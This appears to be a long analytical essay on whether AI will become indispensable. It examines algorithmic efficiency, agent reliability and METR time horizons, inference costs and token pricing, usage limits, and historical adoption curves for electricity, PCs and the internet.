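Small experiments probably underrate better designs, though. Patel and Han think new designs mainly helped by making very large training runs possible, since earlier designs broke down or became too slow at that size. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A test on small models would miss nearly all of that benefit. But careful data selection may help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from almost any data.

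Finding better methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a model in which 10 percent more research compute speeds up progress almost as much as 10 percent more research labour. METR had attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after counting the extra compute Anthropic would have bought to supply its faster researchers. A chip shortage would therefore also slow the search for methods that need less compute.

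Pretraining loss also does not measure much of what makes a model useful. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on this stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

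In 2026 the loss, or prediction error, of OpenAI's models began falling seven times as fast as before, but the models did not improve seven times as fast at the work people give them. Two broad indexes of capability showed no sharp break from their trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer.

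### Doing a task once and doing it every time

Capability is whether a system can do a task at all, and reliability is how often it succeeds. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Narayanan gives the gap between them as one reason that tests of models do not show whether products are useful. For example, passing the bar exam does not show that a model can do a lawyer's daily work, which is not answering exam questions.

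Reliability matters most when a job has many steps and one mistake spoils the result. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of finishing correctly is the chance of getting one step right, multiplied by itself once for each step:

| Success at each step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that gets 95 percent of steps right looks impressive in a short demonstration but fails nearly two out of three 20-step jobs. To finish 99 percent of those jobs, it could make only about one mistake in 2,000 steps.

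This calculation assumes that mistakes are never corrected, an assumption that would make people look unreliable too. Suppose an agent gets 95 percent of steps right at first, but notices and repairs four out of five of its mistakes. Only 1 percent of steps then stay wrong, and its success rate on a 20-step job rises from 36 to 82 percent. If it repairs 49 out of 50, the rate is 98 percent. Learning to check its work can therefore help an agent as much as making far fewer mistakes. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in the length of tasks that AI could complete mainly to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes", along with better reasoning and use of tools.

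Programming suits this kind of repair because an agent can run its code, see an error message and try again. But an agent that has misread a client's instructions will probably check its work against the same misreading. Some mistakes, such as sending a payment to the wrong account, are also impossible to undo.

### METR's time horizons

METR calculates time horizons by giving AI agents many tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve that shows how an agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The usual horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an 80 percent horizon comes from the same curve.

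The 50 percent horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

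The speed of this trend is better established than the 27-hour figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which would put a 27-hour figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. The older tasks had also become too easy for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR has since added longer tasks.

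The same proportional increase in task length is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Improving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

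Horizons shrink quickly when users demand more than an even chance of success. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent but only 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). A rough estimate for stricter standards assumes that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. A 27-hour horizon at 50 percent then becomes almost 9 hours at 80 percent, about 24 minutes at 99 percent and just over 2 minutes at 99.9 percent. For GPT-5, the same assumption gives 44 minutes at 80 percent rather than the measured 25, so these estimates may be too high.

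OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a tougher test of reliability by measuring how the company's agents perform in its own laboratories. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents, working without human help, completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks involving inference.

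*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data and similar data from Google with horizons projected from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80 percent success, the projections are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80 percent only on tasks of about 12 minutes. This is a serious problem for reading METR's graph as a forecast of unattended office work, but the comparison may exaggerate the gap. Some research ideas fail no matter who tries them, and if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not get above 80 percent.

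METR's newer tests also include work that a computer cannot score. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article links the difference between these tasks and computer-scored ones to reinforcement learning, which is hard to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm. An earlier result from Epoch AI also suggests that progress depends on how models are trained. Several measures improved faster when developers adopted heavier reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but a coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools showed no such speedup.

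### Freelance projects and Epoch's own work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. Evaluators count how often an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both its cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

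A client who handed every project to the best agent would still get substandard work more often than not, but could save money anyway. Suppose a freelancer charges $500, and an attempt by AI costs $70 including an expert's time to check it. If the client tries AI first and hires the freelancer when it fails, the average cost is

$70 + 0.587 × $500 ≈ $364

The client saves more than a quarter. AI can therefore be valuable long before it is reliable, provided someone can recognise bad work. The arrangement also keeps freelancers in business, so the client could go back to using them for everything and lose only the saving.

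For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees, and no model met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

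The agents also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that bias cannot benefit from checking its own work, because it will approve mistakes it should fix. Epoch's tasks come from one research organisation and provide little evidence about bookkeeping or customer service, but they reveal a weakness that tests with checkable answers would miss.

### How errors affect people's willingness to use AI

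AI systems can fail at tasks people find easy yet succeed at ones people find hard, an unevenness sometimes called a jagged frontier. One might expect the easy mistakes to destroy trust, since people wouldn't trust someone who can't count the letters in a word with anything harder.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. Some saw errors on the simplest diagrams and others on the most complex. Participants then bid in an auction for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The auction's rules made it sensible to bid what that chance was worth to them.

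People bid less after more errors, but it made little difference whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams. The average bid was 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a gap that could be due to chance. People seem willing to use a tool with faults unlike a human's, at least when the stakes are low and they have seen a clear pattern.

The size of the response to errors is more revealing:

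| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of one use at that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column multiplies the 50-cent reward by the success rate participants had seen. As the tool improved from five errors to one, its value rose by 20 cents but bids rose by only 6. Participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so some may have doubted themselves as much as the tool. Still, if people generally respond this weakly, a large gain in reliability will increase use only modestly until they have more experience with the improved tool.

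### Missing abilities or slow users

People who agree that firms have been slow to hand whole jobs to AI disagree about why. Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI still lacks abilities that workers have, above all learning on the job. A new employee may be of little use in the first month but learns what the boss dislikes, which records contain mistakes and why last year's plan failed. A model can use written notes about these things, but it does not build up skill through months of practice as a person does. Patel thinks that if AI could do a worker's job, firms would adopt it faster than they hire people, because it needs no recruitment and can read the company's files in minutes.

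The opposing view is that AI is already capable of much more work than it does, but users are slow to retrain staff, reorganise and change their rules. Narayanan combines parts of both views. He thinks the gap between capability and reliability slows product development, and that organisations, laws and people's habits then slow the spread of those products.

Programming provides some evidence for Patel's side. The software developer Willison describes November 2025 as a turning point, when new models from Anthropic and OpenAI made coding agents noticeably more useful. He later reported that companies were surprised by how much their staff were spending on AI. The same people in the same firms used AI much more once it improved, so their habits cannot have been the main obstacle. OpenAI's internal results also support Patel's side, because the company is hardly reluctant to use the agents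 it builds, yet they still fail at most of the harder programming. But the rise in the Remote Labor Index from 2.5 to 41.3 percent shows that AI can take on many self-contained projects without learning on the job as an employee does. The index uses freelance projects, which come with instructions written for an outsider, so it is a poor test of the knowledge Patel has in mind.

A better test would be to give an agent and a new employee the same job for six months, with the same files and feedback. If the employee kept improving and the agent did not, the agent would lack the ability to learn on the job, and more compute might not supply it. If the agent performed as well as the employee and the firm still didn't use it more widely, the firm would be limiting its use.

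New companies could provide similar evidence without an experiment, because they have no old procedures to change. If they need far fewer people than established rivals in the same business, AI is already capable enough and the rivals are slow to adopt it. If they hire people for the same jobs as everyone else, AI probably can't do those jobs yet.

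## Will there be enough affordable computing power for everyone to use AI all day?

Even a reliable agent can't become indispensable to people who can't afford to run it. Affordability depends more on how many answers each person uses than on the price of a single answer, which has fallen sharply.

Users share AI companies' chips with training and research. OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and $1.8 billion on inference, according to press reports Epoch AI collected. Less than a tenth of the $5 billion went to the final training runs for released models, and most of the rest went to experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and users in 2025. A company that runs short of chips for its customers can therefore use some of its research chips to serve them.

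### What one answer costs

A model processes the whole request at once, then writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips must read the model's stored numbers from memory, which is why a larger model costs more to run. But each read can serve hundreds of people's answers at the same time.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works this out for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion stored numbers, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. Reading the model takes 869 milliseconds in total, however many users share the rack. Each user adds 0.5 milliseconds of other memory traffic and 1.5 milliseconds of calculation. Since the chips can calculate and fetch data at the same time, the slower of the two sets the pace:

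time in milliseconds = the larger of (869 + 0.5 × users) and (1.5 × users)

With 100 users, the rack needs 919 milliseconds, nearly all to read the model. With 870 users, it needs about 1,300 milliseconds, so each answer costs only a sixth as much. Beyond 870 users, calculation takes up all the time, and adding more users no longer lowers the cost per answer. Real hardware is slower, but serving more users at once still makes each answer cheaper, which favours services that keep their chips busy at all hours.

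Long requests take much more computing power per token generated. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, could together generate 20 billion tokens a second in reply to 8,000-token requests. If each request contained 128,000 tokens, as it easily can when an agent works on a large program, they could generate only 500 million a second, so each token would require 40 times as much hardware.

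### The falling price of a given ability

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

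Other estimates of how fast prices are falling vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall per year for the models that offered the best value, and an earlier study by Epoch AI found falls of 9- to 900-fold per year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, all five tests | 13-fold |
| Mathematics only | 16- to 19-fold |
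| Games only | 7- to 10-fold |
| An ability that has just appeared | 75-fold |
| The same ability two years later | 4.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, weakest models | 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, strongest models | 31-fold |

The earlier Epoch study's estimate is higher partly because it used the price per token, while Gundlach and colleagues used the cost of completing the whole test, which includes the extra tokens that newer models write. Prices probably fall fastest at first because a company can charge a premium for a new ability until its rivals catch up.

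Token prices themselves have fallen more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price halves every 1.1 years for economy models (about a 1.9-fold fall each year) and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. This suggests that most of the 13-fold fall comes from cheap models becoming able to do what only expensive ones could do before. Users get that saving only by switching to the cheaper model. Those who always buy the best model get better answers but may not pay less.

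Test scores also don't include the cost of failed attempts and of checking the work. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article expects these costs to fall much more slowly.

### More tokens for each person

Although reaching a given score became cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of testing models stayed flat or rose. Newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. For some of these models, a single run through a set of programming problems cost thousands of dollars.

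Agents push use up much further. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 23.5 million each per day, according to Epoch AI. An average request on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, has about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output, so the average Meta employee used as many tokens each day as about 3,500 of these requests. Long agent sessions now dominate the traffic on AI servers, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026).

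OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month, as Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Four doublings would increase use 16-fold, enough to cancel out a 13-fold fall in price. The researchers don't pay for their own tokens, so their behaviour is better evidence of how much people would like to use than of how much they would buy.

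### The yearly bill for chat and for agents

Suppose a billion people each use 20,000 tokens a day, at $1 per million tokens:

1 billion × 20,000 × 365 × $1 ÷ 1 million ≈ $7 billion a year

If 100 million workers instead each use 20 million tokens a day through agents, the bill is about $730 billion, which is 100 times as much for a tenth as many people.

Actual token prices in 2026 were close to these assumptions. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports two price indexes. One, from the data company Silicon Data, had fallen 54 percent from its May peak to about $0.95 per million tokens by October. The other, from the payments company Ramp, covers what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic and had fallen to about $0.63.

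| | Chat | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Tokens per person per day | 20,400 (three average requests) | 23.5 million (Meta's average) |
| Price per million tokens | $0.95 | $0.63 |
| Yearly cost per person | $7 | $5,400 |
| Yearly total | $7 billion | $540 billion |

At Silicon Data's price, the agents would cost about $800 billion, about what the largest American cloud companies are on track to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026.

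Chat at this level is cheap enough for almost anyone. Whether an agent is affordable depends on the worker's wage. An employer who pays an engineer $150,000 a year recovers $5,400 if the agent makes the engineer 3.6 percent more productive, but a clerk paid $15,000 would have to become 36 percent more productive to recover the same amount. With heavier use, even engineers need larger gains to cover the cost. Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers up to $300 of tokens a day, which would come to as much as $75,000 over 250 working days.

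Based on Epoch AI's capacity estimates, if everyone on Earth sent three average requests a day to a model like Kimi K2.6, they would need about 1 percent of the capacity of the Blackwell chips of late 2025. A hundred million workers using agents as heavily as Meta's staff would need about a sixth of that capacity, and a billion would need nearly twice the total, assuming requests of 25,000 tokens spread evenly around the clock. The best models need more hardware, so the same chips could serve fewer people. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

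The world already has enough hardware for everyone to chat with AI. It may soon have enough for nearly every office worker to run a mid-range agent all day, but it will not soon have enough for everyone to run the best agent.

Demand may still outgrow supply. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing 3.4-fold a year while demand was growing about 10-fold, so it expected the price of using large models to rise. It also expected everyday users to move to smaller models, which were improving fast enough to replace the large ones. Phillips's figures from October support only half of this forecast. Businesses did switch to cheaper models, which helped to lower average prices. But OpenAI and Anthropic also cut their own prices, which would be unusual if they had more customers than they could serve.

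### Why efficiency could raise the total bill

When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models, many commentators predicted that AI companies would buy fewer chips. Epoch AI argued instead that more efficient methods would increase total spending on compute.

Defenders of this view often cite the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Epoch AI makes the case without relying on the paradox, which doesn't hold everywhere. Better fuel economy, for example, has tended to save drivers money without making them drive much more. Whether total spending on AI rises or falls depends on how strongly use responds to price. If the price falls to a tenth of its current level, spending rises by 60 percent if use grows 16-fold, but falls by 40 percent if use grows only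 sixfold.

Epoch AI gives two reasons to expect the larger response. Better methods make each large training run produce a better model, so companies have more reason to pay for these runs. They also make AI cheaper to use, so businesses will shift spending to it from the things it can replace, above all labour. Americans spend about 0.6 percent of national income on computing hardware, while about 60 percent goes to workers, so spending on hardware has room to grow a hundredfold.

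Spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold while methods were improving quickly, so efficiency gains don't always reduce spending. But they may not have caused the increase, because models were also gaining new abilities that people would have paid for anyway.

The argument fails if AI stays at roughly the level of a chatbot. Once everybody has a good one, making it cheaper to run mostly saves money. Epoch AI points to computers as a precedent. The share of national income that Americans spent on computers grew until about 2000, when it reached roughly 1 percent, and then shrank, although computers kept getting cheaper. The limit on chat spending could be low. In the example above, all eight billion people sending three requests a day would spend less than $60 billion a year in total.

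An early test of Epoch AI's argument came in August and September 2026, when businesses in Ramp's data used more tokens but spent no more on them. Their use had been growing for other reasons too, so lower prices probably didn't increase use enough in those months to raise spending. But two months is a short time for a firm to find new work for cheaper agents. If spending stays flat for a year, the argument will look much weaker.

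### Limits, tiers and advertisements

The advertised prices of consumer subscriptions have mostly stayed the same, and companies have rationed computing power by changing what subscribers get for them. In mid-2026, free users of ChatGPT could send its standard model ten messages every five hours before they dropped to a weaker one, according to New England Public Media's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026). Subscribers paying $20 a month could send up to 1,280 a day. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, says OpenAI introduced subscriptions to cope with demand rather than to make money.

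The tightest limits now fall on people who use agents. Anthropic lowered its quotas at peak hours and rewarded customers for working at other times. OpenAI removed a five-hour cap on its agent products for $20 subscribers, then restored it in late August, according to The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026). It has since tested a single allowance for chat and agent work, which heavy users may exhaust sooner, and reportedly plans to extend it in December (Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner*). Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan reported a 40 percent cut in their quotas after December 1, as McNeal writes in *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits* (2026). For someone who uses the full quota, a cut of that size raises the price per unit of use by 67 percent.

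These limits are evidence that companies can't afford to offer unlimited agent use at a flat monthly price. They are weaker evidence of a physical shortage of chips, because a company with plenty of chips would also want to stop a customer who pays $20 a month from using $300 worth of tokens.

In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements on free users and on subscribers to its cheaper Go plan. Chat costs about $7 a year for each user, which advertising could probably pay for. Advertising suits agents less well, because people have little reason to look at a screen while an assistant works in the background. Turley expects ChatGPT always to have a free version, but he doesn't promise a free version of the more capable assistant he expects to succeed it.

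### Cheap models and the need for profit

People can avoid some of these limits by using open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model about as capable as the GPT-5 of August 2025, cost $4 per million output tokens, against $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guesses that Kimi's developer sells it close to cost, while OpenAI keeps about half the price of its GPT models after paying to run them.

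A company that splits its compute evenly between research and serving users must earn twice the cost of serving those users just to pay for its compute. With a 50 percent margin, OpenAI could do that only if every user paid, but about 50 million of its roughly one billion users subscribe. Even if they all paid, it would have nothing left for salaries.

This is why some economists doubt that low prices can last. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, suggested that prices have fallen partly because investors are covering the companies' losses. But these subsidies are unlikely to explain most of the fall. Prices have also dropped quickly for open-weight models, where competing hosts have less room to charge much above cost. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a threefold yearly fall to better methods, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

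Ending a subsidy would also raise prices only once. If every provider had to double its prices to make a profit, but the price of a given ability otherwise fell 13-fold a year, that price would return to its earlier level in about three months. It would take about five months if prices fell 4.7-fold a year, and 16 months at the 1.7-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for the weakest models.

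Competition makes it hard for a company to raise prices alone. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, says that when a new model appears, billions of dollars of business spending can move from one provider to another within a month. Even if a leading company failed, people could keep running the open-weight models they had already downloaded.

Higher prices would most hurt customers who need the newest model to keep up with competitors. A law firm that can use last year's model will probably pay less each year, even without subsidies. A software company whose rivals all use the latest agents has to pay whatever those agents cost, and so far each generation has used more tokens than the last.

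## Will AI spread faster than electricity, computers and the internet did?

People and institutions can't depend on AI until they adopt it, however cheap and capable it becomes. The forecast assumes they will adopt it soon, and many of its supporters think AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect adoption to take decades. Both sides draw on the same few histories, mainly those of electricity and the personal computer (PC).

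### The S-shaped curve

New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of people to reach. On a graph, the share of people using them traces a stretched S. Economists often describe it with the logistic formula:

share = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−r × (t − m)))

The ceiling is the largest share the technology will ever reach, m is the year it reaches half that share, t is the year being calculated, r is the growth rate, and e is about 2.718. While users are few, their number grows at a nearly constant rate, r. Growth slows as the share approaches the ceiling.

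The time a technology takes to climb from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling depends only on r. At 10 percent, the bottom of the fraction must equal 10, so the power of e equals 9, which happens (ln 9) ÷ r years before the midpoint. At 90 percent, the power of e equals 1/9, which happens (ln 9) ÷ r years after the midpoint. Since ln 9 is about 2.2, the climb takes

2 × 2.2 ÷ r = 4.4 ÷ r years

Electric motors in American factories fit this curve well. They provided less than 5 percent of the power that drove machinery in 1900, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, and about 78 percent in 1929, according to Devine (1983). A logistic curve through 5 and 78 percent, with a ceiling of 100, has a growth rate of 0.145 a year, so the climb took

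4.4 ÷ 0.145 ≈ 30 years

The same curve puts the halfway point in 1920, and Devine reports that electricity had replaced steam as the main source of power by that year.

The formula is hard to use for forecasting because nobody knows the ceiling in advance. According to official survey figures cited in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), the share of American workers who used a computer at work was 25 percent in 1984, 37 percent in 1989, 46 percent in 1993 and 56 percent in 2003. If all workers eventually used one, a curve through the first and last figures would take 62 years to climb from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. But that curve gives only 39 percent for 1993, instead of 46. A curve with a ceiling of 60 percent takes 28 years and comes within two points of both middle figures. In 1989, with only the first two figures, nobody could have told which ceiling was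 right.

### What factories had to change

Edison's first power station began selling electricity in Manhattan in the early 1880s, and within about a year electric motors were driving factory machines. Yet in 1900 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and steam still powered the factories. The economist Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer". He was responding to the economist Robert Solow's 1987 observation that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

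A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a steel shaft running the length of the building, as BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* describes. Belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. The engine had to turn the whole shaft even when only a few machines were working, and every machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, and they saved little.

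The larger gains came from giving each machine its own small motor, which let owners arrange the machines in the order of the work. They had to redesign the building to do this, and Narayanan notes that the new arrangement also gave workers more autonomy, so factories had to hire and train people differently. An owner whose steam plant still ran well had little reason to make these changes until it wore out.

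Productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for over a quarter of a century, then by an average of 6 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, which David later wrote with the economist Gavin Wright. Growth of 1 percent a year raises productivity by 28 percent over 25 years, whereas 6 percent a year raises it by 79 percent in ten. The surge reached nearly every branch of manufacturing, as one would expect if a technology they all used had caused it. It also came late in the S-curve, when motors already supplied half the power.

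Buying motors was not enough because factories also needed complementary investment. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) says that the changes a general-purpose technology requires include new equipment, skills, forms of organisation, laws and habits of mind. He thinks these changes typically take decades and that success is not guaranteed, because firms also spend money on ideas that lead nowhere. A hospital that uses AI to write up doctors' notes but keeps the same appointments, forms and billing is in much the same position as the factory owner who replaced only the engine.

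Factories were unusually slow to electrify partly because the old technology was built into walls and floors that lasted for decades. A marketing agency doesn't have to wait for anything comparable to wear out before it adopts AI. Electrification is therefore a better guide to how fast AI will spread in hospitals and power grids than in office work.

### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment can also make a useful technology look harmful for a while. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce $10 million of goods a year. The firm assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, and output falls to $9 million. Measured productivity falls 10 percent, because official statistics include all 100 workers' hours but not the value of the redesign. When the redesign is finished and the ten return to production, the firm makes $11 million of goods a year. Measured productivity rises 22 percent,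 though it is only 10 percent higher than at the start.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) named this pattern for its shape on a graph, a dip followed by a longer rise. Statistics understate productivity growth while firms build assets that the accounts miss, such as training and new procedures, and overstate it once those assets start to raise output. After adding the missing investment linked to research, software and computer hardware, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the level of American productivity was 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The gap was still widening 40 years after the first popular PCs. For AI, they found a small but growing effect.

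The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI over a few years of flat productivity, but it is not evidence that productivity will later rise. A useless technology that took up workers' time would produce the same dip. Telling the two cases apart early would require looking at what firms are spending the time on and whether those that reorganised first are becoming more productive than the rest.

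### Starting the clock at GPT-2 or at ChatGPT

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports the first nationally representative American survey of generative AI use at work and at home. Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video on request. The survey's question follows one that an official survey had asked about computers since 1984, which makes the answers unusually easy to compare. In late 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, 27 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 25 percent who used a computer for theirs in 1984, three years after the IBM PC appeared.

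*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* dates each technology from its first mass-market product, using dates chosen partly by asking ChatGPT. It acknowledges that three popular computers, including the Apple II, had already gone on sale in 1977, and that an earlier start date would make computers appear to have spread more slowly. The working paper found that AI had spread at work as fast as the PC. The published version raises the share of adults using AI in late 2024 from 40 to 45 percent, and concludes that AI spread faster than the PC at work too.

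Esposito and Zhang instead count from the first usable product, which they take to be GPT-2, a text generator OpenAI announced in February 2019. By spring 2026, 45 percent of employed Americans used generative AI for their jobs. The table shows how long each technology took to reach about that level.

| | From the first usable product | From the mass-market standard |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI (45%) | 7 years (GPT-2, 2019) | 3.5 years (ChatGPT, 2022) |
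| PC (46%) | 16 years (Apple II and others, 1977) | 12 years (IBM PC, 1981) |
| Internet (42%) | 6 years (commercial opening, 1995) | 6 years (same date) |

AI has spread faster than the PC whether we count from ChatGPT or GPT-2. It has spread much faster than the internet counting from ChatGPT, but only about as fast counting from GPT-2. ChatGPT is the better starting point for comparing numbers of users, since hardly anyone outside research could have used GPT-2 for their job in 2019. GPT-2 is more useful for measuring how long an invention takes to become a popular product. That took 3.7 years for AI, hardly less than the four years it took for the PC.

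Comparing how long each technology took to climb through the same range of adoption avoids having to choose a starting date. The share of workers using generative AI at work rose from 33 percent in mid-2024 to 45 percent two years later. Computer use took about five years to make the same rise, from around 1987 to 1992. Internet use grew faster than either, from 26 percent of workers in 2000 to 42 percent in 2001, but it was still at 42 percent in 2003.

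That pause is a warning against extrapolating AI's adoption trend. If every worker eventually uses AI, the last two years imply that use will take about 17 years to climb from 10 to 90 percent of workers, reaching 90 percent by late 2035. If use levels off at 60 percent of workers, the climb from 10 to 90 percent of that ceiling is faster, taking ten years and nearly finishing by the end of 2028, but 40 percent of workers never use AI. Both projections fit the two AI figures exactly.

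### Any use or deep use

All these figures count anybody who answers yes to a question about use. In the working paper by Bick and colleagues, only 9 percent of workers had used AI every workday in the previous week. Of those who used it at work, 21 percent spent less than 15 minutes on it on the days they did so. AI assisted between 1 and 5 percent of all American working hours, or between 1 and 7 percent in the published version. Even in May 2026, with 62 percent of Americans using generative AI somewhere in their lives, only a quarter of users did so daily, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

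Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, allowing for hours of use and the price of a PC, AI may well have spread much more slowly than computers. The computer survey recorded who used one but not for how long, so nobody can check this directly. But a rough threshold is easy to calculate. With 25 percent of workers using computers in 1984, computers would have taken up 5 percent of working hours if each user spent a fifth of the day on one:

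0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05

That is a little over an hour and a half in an eight-hour day. Secretaries and other office staff were among the main early PC users, and many probably spent far longer than that at a keyboard. So people probably used PCs more heavily than they use AI at the same stage.

Hours are becoming a worse measure, though. An agent can work through the night after five minutes of instructions, and a survey of workers' time would record only those five minutes.

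Deep use can also rise quickly when a product makes it easier. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose them on a given day, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). Use of these models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model for users. Having to pick a model from a menu had been a large part of the obstacle, so the low figure was weaker evidence of slow human habits than it had seemed.

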